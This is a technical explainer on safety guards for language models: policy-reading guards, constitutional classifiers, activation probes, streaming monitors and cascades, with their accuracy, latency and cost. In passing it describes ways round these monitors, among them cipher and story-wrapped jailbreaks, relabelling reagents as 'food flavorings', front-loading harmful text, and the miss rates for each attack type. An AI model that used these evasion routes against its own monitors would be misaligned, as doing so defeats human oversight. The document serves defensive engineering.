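A detailed policy may have exceptions that a guard can't apply reliably in one step. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that reason about a policy the developer supplies at run time. The trade publication TechInformed reports that the smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a typical setup, in which the policy is the system prompt and the model writes out its reasoning before ending with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

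An operator can change the policy by editing a document, without labeling data or retraining the model. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* says this lets a company deploy new rules in hours instead of weeks. Badly written rules can be deployed just as quickly, so the operator still needs a set of test cases to run before each change.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and about 32% for the models OpenAI built them from. The scores are low partly because the test is strict. A guard that judged each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time. The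 test set is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't check it.

On the public ToxicChat dataset, the larger model had an F1 score of 79.3% and the smaller one 79.9%. A dedicated classifier with 770 million parameters, trained on ToxicChat examples, reaches 82.2%. This fits OpenAI's warning that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform models that reason from a policy.

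The other limitation OpenAI gives is the time and computation the models need, which the technical report says makes them hard to apply to all of a platform's content. However, OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for "real-time context and automation at scale". For its own similar model, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what to check, and sometimes runs the check while the user is already reading the answer. Maginative reports OpenAI's own figure that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power in recent launches.

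The written reasoning is useful to a reviewer, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including rules that don't match the policy supplied. A reviewer should therefore compare it with the policy before using it to settle an appeal.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, tried to keep the benefit of reasoning without having the guard write it out. They started from ARBITER, an earlier guard that writes the most plausible harmless reading of a request, then the most plausible harmful reading, then a comparison of the two. ARBITER took 9.8 seconds per request on an H100.

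Their new guard, LR-Guard, replaces the three texts with 32 special tokens after the request, 8 for each reading and 16 for the comparison. The model processes all of these in the same pass as the request. Training makes the model's activations at those tokens resemble ARBITER's activations for the corresponding text. If $h_i$ summarises ARBITER's activations for part $i$ of the reasoning and $z_i$ summarises LR-Guard's, this part of the training minimises

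$$\sum_{i} \left[1 - \cos(h_i, z_i)\right]$$

which is zero when each pair points in the same direction. Training also rewards correct verdicts and requires a second set of add-on weights to reconstruct ARBITER's text from the stored activations. An operator runs this second set only when somebody asks for the reasons.

LR-Guard gives a verdict and marks the unsafe phrases in 0.5 seconds, about 19 times faster than ARBITER. The verdict alone takes 70 ms, and a verdict with full written reasons takes 2.8 seconds. The table compares LR-Guard with other guards by F1 on three datasets. The versions of LEG and LR-Guard shown were trained only on AEGIS2.0, so the other two columns measure how well they transfer to other datasets.

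| Guard | Parameters | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | Time per request (H100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEG, smallest | 22 million | 84.2% | 69.7% | 56.6% | 8 ms |
| LEG, largest | 304 million | 87.5% | 79.0% | 70.0% | 15 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 49.6% | 47.2% | not given | 59 ms |
| LR-Guard | 8 billion | 88.0% | 82.9% | 70.4% | 505 ms |

LR-Guard has 26 times as many parameters as the largest LEG model, but scores only half a point higher on the dataset they both trained on and about four points higher on WildGuardMix. Both models' scores drop by far more than that on ToxicChat. For a service whose traffic resembles the training data, the smaller LEG encoder is the better choice.

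LR-Guard's false positives vary just as widely. After training on WildGuardMix, it flagged 6% of the harmless prompts in that dataset, 4% of those in XSTest and 40% of those in AEGIS2.0. Some of the 40% may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful, since each dataset uses its own definitions. An operator's definition may differ just as much from the one the guard was trained on.

F1 on a benchmark is also a poor guide to performance in a service where harmful requests are rare. In one run, LR-Guard trained and tested on ToxicChat had an F1 of 84%, catching 85% of unsafe prompts and flagging 1.4% of harmless ones. In the imaginary service, it would catch about 85 of the 100 harmful requests a day and flag about 13,800 harmless ones, giving an F1 of about 1%.

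The reconstructed reasons need the same caution as OpenAI's. One annotator checked 100 examples and found that all three parts kept the meaning of ARBITER's text in 72. In 15, the conclusion of the reconstructed comparison differed from LR-Guard's verdict. LR-Guard also produces these reasons after the decision, so they are at best a reconstruction of what ARBITER would have written. Because Islam and colleagues used one short definition of "unsafe" in both training and testing, an operator with a different policy would probably have to retrain LR-Guard.

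### Making training data from written rules

LEG's results on XSTest and LR-Guard's on AEGIS2.0 suggest that the choice of training data can matter more than the size of the guard. Inan and colleagues took the opening prompts from an existing collection of conversations, generated answers to them, and had Meta's red team label all 13,997 prompt-answer pairs by hand. The labels are careful but cover only the subjects in the collection, and the red team would have to repeat the work for a new policy.

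*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a faster method, which Anthropic used for the deployed system mentioned earlier. It begins with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution, and generates the examples from it:

1. People write the rules. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.
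2. A language model without safety training writes requests for every item on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The developers fine-tune the guard on these examples, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless requests.

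The pool in the last step can't replace the permitted list. Hardly any ordinary requests are about chemistry, so in a training set with only forbidden requests and everyday chat, almost every chemistry request would be harmful. A guard could then do very well in training by flagging all of them, but it would also flag a student's homework. The permitted list adds harmless requests that share the vocabulary of the harmful ones, so the guard has to learn what separates them. *Constitutional Classifiers* calls this essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

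Training a guard model on harmless requests that contain the same alarming terms as violations can greatly reduce false positives. COGNIT-Guard, whose training set included legal questions of this kind, cut them from 85 to one. It did poorly on general questions, so the benefit may not extend beyond the subjects covered in training. The operator's own log of false positives is therefore a good source of permitted examples, because each one points to a type of harmless request that the training data lacked.

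When a rule changes, the developers edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the guard. This is slower than editing a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, but the guard can be small enough to check every request. An operator could also use both, with a policy-reading guard to enforce an urgent new rule until the classifier is retrained.

### Screening before the model runs

A separate guard and a probe can be trained on the same labelled examples, but only the guard can reject a request before the frozen model starts processing it. This saves almost no computation when harmful requests are rare. It is more useful when the frozen model belongs to another company, because a guard on the operator's own server can stop a flagged request before it leaves the operator's systems. This helps if the policy covers confidential data as well as dangerous subjects.

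A guard model needs only the text of a request, so one guard can screen requests to several models that the operator accesses through APIs. The operator can replace any of these models without refitting the guard, but should still repeat the tests afterwards, because a more capable model may understand a disguised request that neither the old model nor the guard understood.

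## Reading the frozen model's own internal signals

A separate, smaller guard model may fail to understand a disguised request, such as one written in cipher, that the frozen model goes on to answer. A probe is less likely to have this problem because it reads the frozen model's own activations, which should reflect the request's meaning if the model has worked it out. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did.

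### Why activations carry information about harm

To predict text well, a language model has to learn to represent what a passage is about as well as which words it contains. A request for help with a burglary and a question about a burglary in a novel share many words but call for different continuations, so the model's activations for them should differ.

Krishna and colleagues measured how much these activations help. They trained a 25-million-parameter guard that received only text, and an add-on network of the same size that also received a 7-billion-parameter model's activations at every layer. At detecting claims in a summary that the source didn't support, the guard had an AUC of 0.61, a linear probe on the large model's activations 0.83, and the add-on network 0.88. The activations helped less with detecting unsafe requests, where the guard and the linear probe both had an AUC of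 0.90 and the add-on network 0.93.

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, trained a separate linear probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B, an open model. The average F1 over seven safety datasets peaked at about 79% in the middle layers and was lower in the last layer. They suggest that early layers mostly represent words and grammar, middle layers represent meaning, and the last layers turn that meaning into a prediction of the next token. The useful information is also concentrated in a small share of the activations. In Llama-3.2-1B, a classifier that used 571 of the 32,706 available activations had an average F1 of 84.0%, compared with 85.7% for one that used them all.

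### From activations to a score

For each token, a layer of the model produces a list of numbers $a$, often several thousand long. A linear probe has one weight for each number, plus a constant $b$:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Researchers call this sum the logit. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50%, +4 becomes 98% and −4 becomes 2%. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, using examples labelled by people or another model. To use several layers, the developer joins their activations into one longer list.

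Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe of this kind on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe has to give a score after every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through, but each training example has only one label for the whole conversation. They changed the training in two ways to deal with this.

The first was to average the logits over the latest $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

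Suppose one harmless token has a logit of +12 while its neighbours have −2. Without averaging, the probe would give this token a probability of almost 100% of being harmful. Averaging over the last 16 tokens gives a logit of about −1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 25%. Averaging also delays detection a little. If the logits change from −2 to a steady +3 when an answer turns harmful, the average becomes positive only at the seventh harmful token. In use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with an exponential moving average, which stores only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

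The second change concerns conversations that begin harmlessly. Two conversations might open with the same question about how factories make ammonia, after which one moves on to crop yields and is labelled harmless, while the other moves on to explosives and is labelled harmful. The model computes each token's activations only from the text so far, so they are identical during the opening, and the probe has to give both openings the same probability $p$ of being harmful. The standard training loss is $-\log p$ for the harmful conversation and $-\log(1-p)$ for the harmless one. Their average is 0.69 if the probe outputs 50%, but 1.97 if it correctly outputs 2%. Plain training therefore trains the probe to give an innocent question about ammonia a 50% chance of being harmful.

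Cunningham and colleagues instead multiply the loss at each token by a weight that grows with the probe's own score:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 1$$

If the opening of the harmful conversation has logits of −4 and the part about explosives has +4, each token of the later part counts about 3,000 times as much. The probe is then barely penalized for giving the opening a low score. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting penalizes false alarms heavily, which suits a system in which a single flag stops the answer. If 10 of 1,000 averaged logits are +4 and the rest −4, those ten tokens get 97% of the weight, compared with 1% under a plain average.

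In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, with every classifier's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the smaller of two separate guards and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Leaving out either training change, or using fewer layers, let more attacks through. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guards did, which would matter to a service used by many chemists. The attacks had been collected earlier, so none were designed to defeat this probe.

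The probe and the guards tend to make different mistakes. Averaging the probe's logit with the Haiku guard's stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining two guards did. Anthropic's production system therefore uses a probe as the first stage of a cascade.

### The number of operations

Each weight in a linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per token. For a model with $L$ layers and $d$ activations per layer, this makes $2Ld$ operations. Cunningham and colleagues work out an example for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which they take to have 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each:

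$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 = 376{,}832$$

A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many as the probe. Doubling both of the probe's dimensions would still leave the guard needing about 5,000 times as many operations. The probe adds 0.0007% to the roughly 54 billion operations per token that the 27-billion-parameter model itself needs.

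A guard fine-tuned from the frozen model can't share that model's computation in this way. Krishna and colleagues built one with LoRA and had to run all 7 billion parameters again, because fine-tuning had changed the activations at every layer.

### Long inputs and the probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short requests, then tested them on very long ones, made by adding whole code repositories to a request. The harmless long requests averaged over 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the input missed 99.1% of the harmful long requests.

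Averaging causes the failure. Suppose each token in a 100-token harmful request has a logit of +5, and each token in the code around it has a logit of −1. The average is +2 in a 200-token prompt but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt.

An attention probe, which learns to weight some tokens more than others, has the same problem to a lesser degree. If each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens have 94% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt and less than 2% in a 900,000-token prompt. The attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks.

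One remedy is to train on long inputs, which cut the attention probe's misses to 1.3%. But the activations for so many tokens did not fit in the memory of Google's chips, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for designs that would work on long inputs after training only on short ones. Their MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum:

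$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \left(v_h \cdot y_j\right)$$

Here $y_j$ is the output of a small neural network applied to the activations at token $j$, and each of the $H$ "heads" has its own learned weights $v_h$. Every head uses only its highest-scoring token, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the score.

Using the maximum token score creates the opposite risk, because each additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million had a misleadingly high score, a 1,000-token prompt would have a 0.1% chance of containing such a token, and a 900,000-token prompt would have a 59% chance. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs.

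The design they selected for further tests is a compromise that takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest, so a single odd token has less influence. The table compares it with the other designs on four of the nine test sets.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
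|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 38.5% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a guard | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

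The new design solves the problem of long inputs, but it still misses many disguised attacks. The selected probe missed a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns and more than two fifths of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The paper also claims that its best probes outperform language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Its main results support the claim about cost better than the one about accuracy. In the overall error score, false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 2.04%, lower than any probe, while the selected probe scores 2.64%. The error bars are wide, so it is fairer to call their accuracy comparable.

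Their results also suggest that developers gain more from choosing a better probe design than from retraining the same one. The typical error fell from 6.4% with the averaged linear probe to 2.5% with the best design. Training each probe from 100 random starting points and keeping the best usually gained only 0.3 percentage points over the median one. They also used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the most successful ones, to try about 2,500 designs. It arrived at probes similar to MultiMax on its own, and its final design had about the same error as the selected probe.

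Google now uses probes to detect cyberattack misuse in the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this deployment. The error rates above come from the company's own test sets. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short, harmless coding requests, which would be about 7,000 a day if all of the imaginary service's traffic were of this kind. That is too many to refuse outright, but the service could run a second check on them.

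### Using the activations of a guard model

A guard model is also a language model, so a probe can use its activations instead of the verdict it writes. Jiao and colleagues tried this with a method called SIREN:

1. They average each layer's activations over all tokens and train a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero.
2. They keep the activations with the largest weights.
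3. They scale these by how well each layer's probe did on validation data, so that better layers count for more.
4. A small neural network takes the combined list and produces the score.

SIREN raised the average F1 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on seven datasets from 77.0% to 87.1%. The guard's activations evidently contained information that its written verdicts did not reflect. But SIREN also reached 86.3% on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, without any guard fine-tuning. An operator who already runs that model could get nearly the same accuracy without a separate guard.

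The ten-point gain overstates the benefit of reading activations, because SIREN trained on examples from the seven datasets used to test it. Some of the gain must come from learning each dataset's definition of harmful, whereas Llama Guard 3 followed its own policy. Jiao and colleagues also tested SIREN on a dataset of reasoning texts it had not trained on, and it still beat guards of about 8 billion parameters by an average of 11.2 points.

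In *PGuard*'s less favourable re-test, SIREN's average F1 was 0.741 on requests and 0.737 on answers. On S-Eval, a dataset it had not trained on, SIREN scored 0.558 and 0.365. The difference may be partly due to the measure. Jiao and colleagues average the F1 for harmful and harmless examples, which tends to give a higher figure when most examples are harmless, while *PGuard* appears to use the F1 for harmful examples alone. *PGuard* also presents a competing method, but an operator should still not expect 87% on unfamiliar traffic.

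*NExT-Guard* (2026) needs no extra training. It argues that a well-trained guard already represents the risk of each token in its activations, even if it was trained only on labels for whole texts. In *PGuard*'s re-test, this approach had an average F1 of 0.791 on requests but only 0.634 on answers, so extra training still seems worthwhile for checking answers.

### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

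A module that stops an answer whenever any token's score exceeds the threshold must be very accurate on each token. If each token had a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the module would stop about 10% of harmless 1,000-token answers.

*PlugGuard*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, addresses this with a memory that accumulates evidence from token to token. An earlier paper, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, has the same subtitle and describes a module with the same named components, benchmark and size, so Kelp is almost certainly PlugGuard's earlier name. At each token, the main step in updating Kelp's memory $s$ is

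$$s_t = (1 - g_t)\,s_{t-1} + g_t\,\hat{s}_t$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is a proposed new memory based on the latest activations and $g_t$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old memory it replaces. Strong evidence of harm can change the memory quickly, while ambiguous tokens change it little.

Kelp's training data, like that of Cunningham and colleagues, had labels only for whole texts. Training therefore treats the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. Two further penalties limit jumps in the score and drops after it has risen. The method assumes that answers start harmlessly, but an attacker could get the model to begin with the dangerous part.

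The memory and the training rule work much better together than separately. On the WildGuard dataset, a simple probe had an F1 of 0.50 when any single token could trigger a flag. Adding only the memory raised it to 0.51, adding only the training rule lowered it to 0.41, and adding both raised it to 0.83. In another test, replacing every flagged answer with a refusal reduced the share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 2.0%, while the MT-Bench score fell only from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10.

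Kelp has 20 million parameters, far more than a linear probe, but it adds little delay. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, it raised the total time from 22.68 to 23.10 seconds. The increase is 1.9%, or 0.42 ms per token, which a reader watching the answer appear would not notice.

On a busy server, the number of operations is a poor guide to the delay. A graphics chip needs time to start each small calculation, and if the server has to wait for a safety score before continuing, every request in the batch waits too. *PGuard*, from the same Alibaba group as Kelp, is largely about avoiding these waits. Its main measures are:

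- **Scoring less often.** The memory takes in every token, but the classifier can run only once every ten, for example, which removes about 90% of the scoring work. A harmful passage may then continue for up to nine more tokens before the next score.
- **Reading the request in parallel.** One version of the memory is a running average. *PGuard* rewrites this as a matrix multiplication, so that the chip can process a block of tokens at once instead of one after another. This matters because the reading phase caused most of the added delay.
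- **Combining small calculations.** Nine classifiers for different kinds of risk would normally need eighteen matrix multiplications. *PGuard* merges them into two.
- **Not waiting for the scores.** The chip sends scores to the rest of the system while it continues with the next tokens.

These measures kept *PGuard*'s overhead on the 122-billion-parameter model below 1.3% in the version without a memory. On the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the best versions had an average F1 of 0.836 on requests, about the same as the 0.834 of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate 8-billion-parameter guard. On answers, the best version reached 0.860, compared with 0.881 for the best separate guard. Among the harmful answers it caught, *PGuard* flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text.

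A probe that adds almost no delay can still produce too many false positives to refuse requests by itself. *PGuard*'s versions flagged between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text requests from collections of ordinary prompts. At those rates, the imaginary service would flag 37,000 to 50,000 harmless requests a day.

### What probes require from the operator

Besides access to the model, the operator of a probe needs serving software that exposes the activations without slowing down. *PGuard* works with SGLang, a widely used serving system, without changes to SGLang's code. Support for vLLM, another such system, is still in development.

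Refitting the probe after a model update takes little computation. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN for Qwen3-4B in 6 hours on one data-centre chip, and Li and colleagues trained Kelp on 9,000 examples in about an hour. Collecting and labelling new answers from the new model can take longer. Li and colleagues partly avoided this by training on answers from other models, although the new model still had to process those answers. For Qwen3-8B, answers from the closely related Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as its own, while answers from Llama-3.1-8B worked noticeably worse. After refitting, the operator has to set the threshold again. *PGuard* uses separate thresholds for every model, for requests and answers, and for text and images.

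With a probe, the frozen model still has to read harmful requests. A separate guard can block them first, but this rarely reduces total computation, because the guard has to read the harmless requests too. A 4-billion-parameter guard needs about 15% as much computation to read a request as a 27-billion-parameter model does, so it would reduce the total only if over 15% of requests were harmful. That might happen during a flood of automated attacks, but in the imaginary service the share is 0.01%.

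## Working out and reducing the added delay and computing cost

A safety module can add delay, computation, or both, and one that adds little of one may add a lot of the other. For example, a guard model running on its own chip may add no delay but still increase the computing bill by a fifth. A tiny filter uses almost no computation, but if it has to finish before the model starts, every user waits for it.

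### In series or in parallel

When a guard runs in series, it finishes before the frozen model starts, so the two delays add up. When it runs in parallel, both start together and the application shows nothing until it has the verdict, so only the longer delay counts:

$$T_{\text{series}} = T_g + T_m, \qquad T_{\text{parallel}} = \max(T_g, T_m)$$

Here $T_g$ is the guard's time and $T_m$ is the time to first token without a module, which is 400 ms in the imaginary service. Li and colleagues, who built HoloAegis, say that large generative guards take more than 180 ms, but they don't show a measurement. A 180 ms guard would raise the wait for the first token to 580 ms in series and leave it at 400 ms in parallel. A 600 ms guard would raise it to 1,000 ms in series and 600 ms in parallel.

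The difference matters more for agents, which call the model many times per task, with each call depending on the result of the last. If an agent makes 50 calls, running a 180 ms check in series with each one adds 9 seconds to the task.

Running the guard in parallel wastes some computation, because the model starts work on requests that the guard then rejects. The waste is usually small. If the guard flags 1% of requests after 180 ms of a 400 ms wait, the service throws away at most 0.45% of the work done before the first token. This share rises during a flood of attacks. If another company runs the model, the operator may have to pay for the rejected requests too. That company will also have received them, so a parallel check can't keep confidential data inside the operator's own systems. The time saving also depends on separate hardware, since the guard and the model slow each other down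 when they share a chip.

A parallel check is unsafe if the model can act before the verdict arrives. An application can discard text that nobody has seen, but it can't undo an email, a payment or a deleted file. It can avoid this problem by letting the model start at once but holding every tool call until the guard has finished. If the model needs 400 ms for its first token and 20 ms for each later one, it takes about 2.4 seconds to write a 100-token step. The guard's verdict arrives after 180 ms, long before the tool call is ready, so the agent avoids nearly all of the 9-second delay. Web searches must also wait for the verdict, because a query or a web address can carry private data out of the system.

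### Checking while the answer streams

A module can check an answer as it streams without delaying the first token, but some harmful text may appear before the module cuts the answer off. An operator who can't accept this can release the answer in blocks, checking each block first. With blocks of ten tokens and 20 ms per token, the first token waits for nine more, which adds 180 ms, as much as the guard in series. After that, text arrives in bursts but at the normal average speed. Smaller blocks shorten the wait but need more frequent checks.

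Stopping an answer also depends on the software around the classifier. During red-teaming for *Constitutional Classifiers*, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the result came from a software fault that sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. Those roughly hundred words could easily include the quantity or temperature that an attacker needs.

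A module that reads the model's activations adds a small delay at each step. *PGuard* measured this delay with inputs of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, answers of 512 tokens and eight requests running at a time. The time to first token rose by at most 3.56%, and the time for each later token by at most 3.07%. In the imaginary service, a 3.56% rise in the time to first token would add about 14 ms. The measurements are the developers' own and contain some noise. In one setting, the model wrote 0.93% faster with the module than without it, so a difference of less than one percentage point between two versions probably means little.

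### What a latency figure leaves out

The table gives the time some guards take to check one request at a time. People other than the developers measured the last two.

| Guard | Chip | Time per request | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoloAegis (small encoder) | Nvidia T4 | 10.6 ms | its developers |
| COGNIT-Guard's encoder (322 million parameters) | Huawei Ascend 910C | 21.8 ms | its developer |
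| CLM-8B (8 billion parameters) | Huawei Ascend 910C | 45.8 ms | COGNIT-Guard's developer |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | Nvidia H100 | 59 ms | Islam and Surdeanu |

CLM-8B, a model from Stanford and Nvidia, took less time than a Llama Guard model with an eighth of its parameters. The two ran on different chips, but CLM-8B also scores a choice in a single pass, while Llama Guard has to generate its verdict token by token. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to delay when the designs differ.

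The delay also depends on the length of the request, which neither *COGNIT-Guard* nor Li and colleagues give in tokens. COGNIT-Guard's first check, run on an ordinary processor, took 38.9 ms on one test set and 22.8 ms on another with shorter questions. Li and colleagues list both 10.4 ms and 16.2 ms for the same encoder in different tests, without explaining the difference. An operator should measure a guard on the chips it will run on, with requests as long as those it will receive.

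Dividing a batch's processing time by its number of requests shows how much computing time each request uses, but understates the delay. A chip works more efficiently when it handles many requests together, and *COGNIT-Guard* reports that CLM-8B needs only 6.6 ms per request in batches of 64. But every request has to wait for the whole batch, which takes 64 times as long, about 425 ms. The imaginary service receives about 12 requests a second on average, so it would also need more than five seconds to collect 64 of them.

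Requests may have to queue too. If they arrive at random and a guard handles them one at a time, each taking a time $T$, the average wait before the check begins is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{2(1-\rho)}\,T$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the time that the guard is busy. For a 180 ms guard, the average wait is 90 ms when it is busy half the time, 360 ms at 80% and 810 ms at 90%. A guard that looks fast in a test on an idle machine can easily become the slowest part of a busy service, so the operator has to pay for spare capacity.

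Some delays are easy to avoid. COGNIT-Guard's first check takes 85.4 ms instead of 38.9 ms when it also collects similar past cases for a human reviewer, but the software can collect them after the verdict. The encoder took 48.2 ms from a cold start and 21.8 ms when its weights were already loaded in the chip's memory. An operator who unloads a guard between requests to save memory would lose this gain.

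### Sending only suspicious requests to the expensive check

The usual way to cut the computing cost is a cascade, in which a cheap first check sees all traffic and an expensive one sees only what the first flags. If the first check costs $c_1$ per request, the second costs $c_2$, and the first sends on a share $p$ of the traffic, the average cost per request is

$$c = c_1 + p \cdot c_2$$

A cascade runs the first check on every request and the second on only a share $p$ of them. If the checks use $c_1$ and $c_2$ compute per request, the cascade uses less compute than running the second check on everything when $p$ is less than $1 - c_1/c_2$. For example, if the first check uses a third as much compute as the second, the cascade saves compute as long as fewer than two thirds of requests go on to the second.

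The formula for delay looks similar but includes the time $t_d$ needed to pass a request from one check to the other:

$$t = t_1 + p\,(t_d + t_2)$$

*COGNIT-Guard*'s cascade averaged 41.6 ms per request, slightly faster than using its encoder alone would be if every request had to travel over the same connection. The encoder takes 21.8 ms, but passing a request to it adds 28.8 ms, for a total of about 50.6 ms. The 5.4% of requests that needed both of the cascade's checks took 89.5 ms.

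The share $p$ depends heavily on the traffic. For one version of its module, *PGuard* reports flagging 0.215% of answers to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, which would avoid about 99.8% of second checks. Versions on smaller models flagged 0.14% to 0.24% of Alpaca answers, but 4.4% to 5.4% of answers in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. An operator who planned for the Alpaca rate but received traffic like WildChat could need more than twenty times the expected capacity for the second check.

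The design of the first check also affects $p$. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage picks out conversations on a dangerous subject, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for attempts to get harmful information. A subject filter is simple and should be hard to confuse, but at a company full of biologists it would send most of the traffic to the second check. An attacker can also raise $p$ deliberately. If the imaginary service normally rechecks 55,000 requests a day and somebody sends another 200,000 suspicious ones, the second check needs nearly five times its usual capacity.

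A cascade can't catch anything that its first check misses. If the first check catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. *PGuard* tests a cascade in which a reasoning guard reviews everything that the module flags. The F1 score rose from 95.2% to 96.7%, but only because false alarms fell; the share of harmful texts caught stayed at 95.2%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 62 harmful texts in which false alarms fell from three to one. The first check therefore needs a low threshold, even though this sends more harmless requests to the second check.

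### Anthropic's two generations of classifiers

The two systems described in Anthropic's papers show how much a cascade can save. The 2025 system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier for requests and another for answers. It had no cascade, so both checked all traffic. After each token, the answer classifier predicted whether the complete answer would be harmful. It stored its calculations for earlier tokens so that it didn't have to reread the answer from the start each time.

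The early prototype was based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In the imaginary service, that increase would mean 3,800 more refusals a day.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the design because attackers had found a gap between the two classifiers. For example, a user could ask the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", and the answer would look harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. Their exchange classifier reads the request first and then the answer together with it, in small batches of tokens. This closes the gap but takes more computation, because a model the size of Haiku now reads the answers instead of a smaller one.

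They reduced the cost in two steps. In the first, a classifier about a third of the size of the second stage read everything and sent on about 10% of the traffic. In the second, a linear probe on the protected model's activations replaced this small classifier and sent on 5.5%. For these conversations, the final score combines the logits of both stages:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

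If the probe gives +3, which alone would mean a 95% probability of harm, and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.15, or about a 46% probability of harm. Including the probe takes no extra computation, because its score already exists.

The table compares the four systems. The computing cost is relative to Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design, and the last column applies the refusal rates to the imaginary service.

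| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals of real traffic | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 380 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 360 |
| Probe, then probe and larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 500 |

The fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% is not all due to the new design. The original version of the older design added 0.38 percentage points, but its rate here is 0.073% because Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it and reset its threshold. Two of the other systems refused even less than the final one. The systems also protected different models. The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores.

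The costs fit the cascade formula well. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the cascade with two classifiers costs

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

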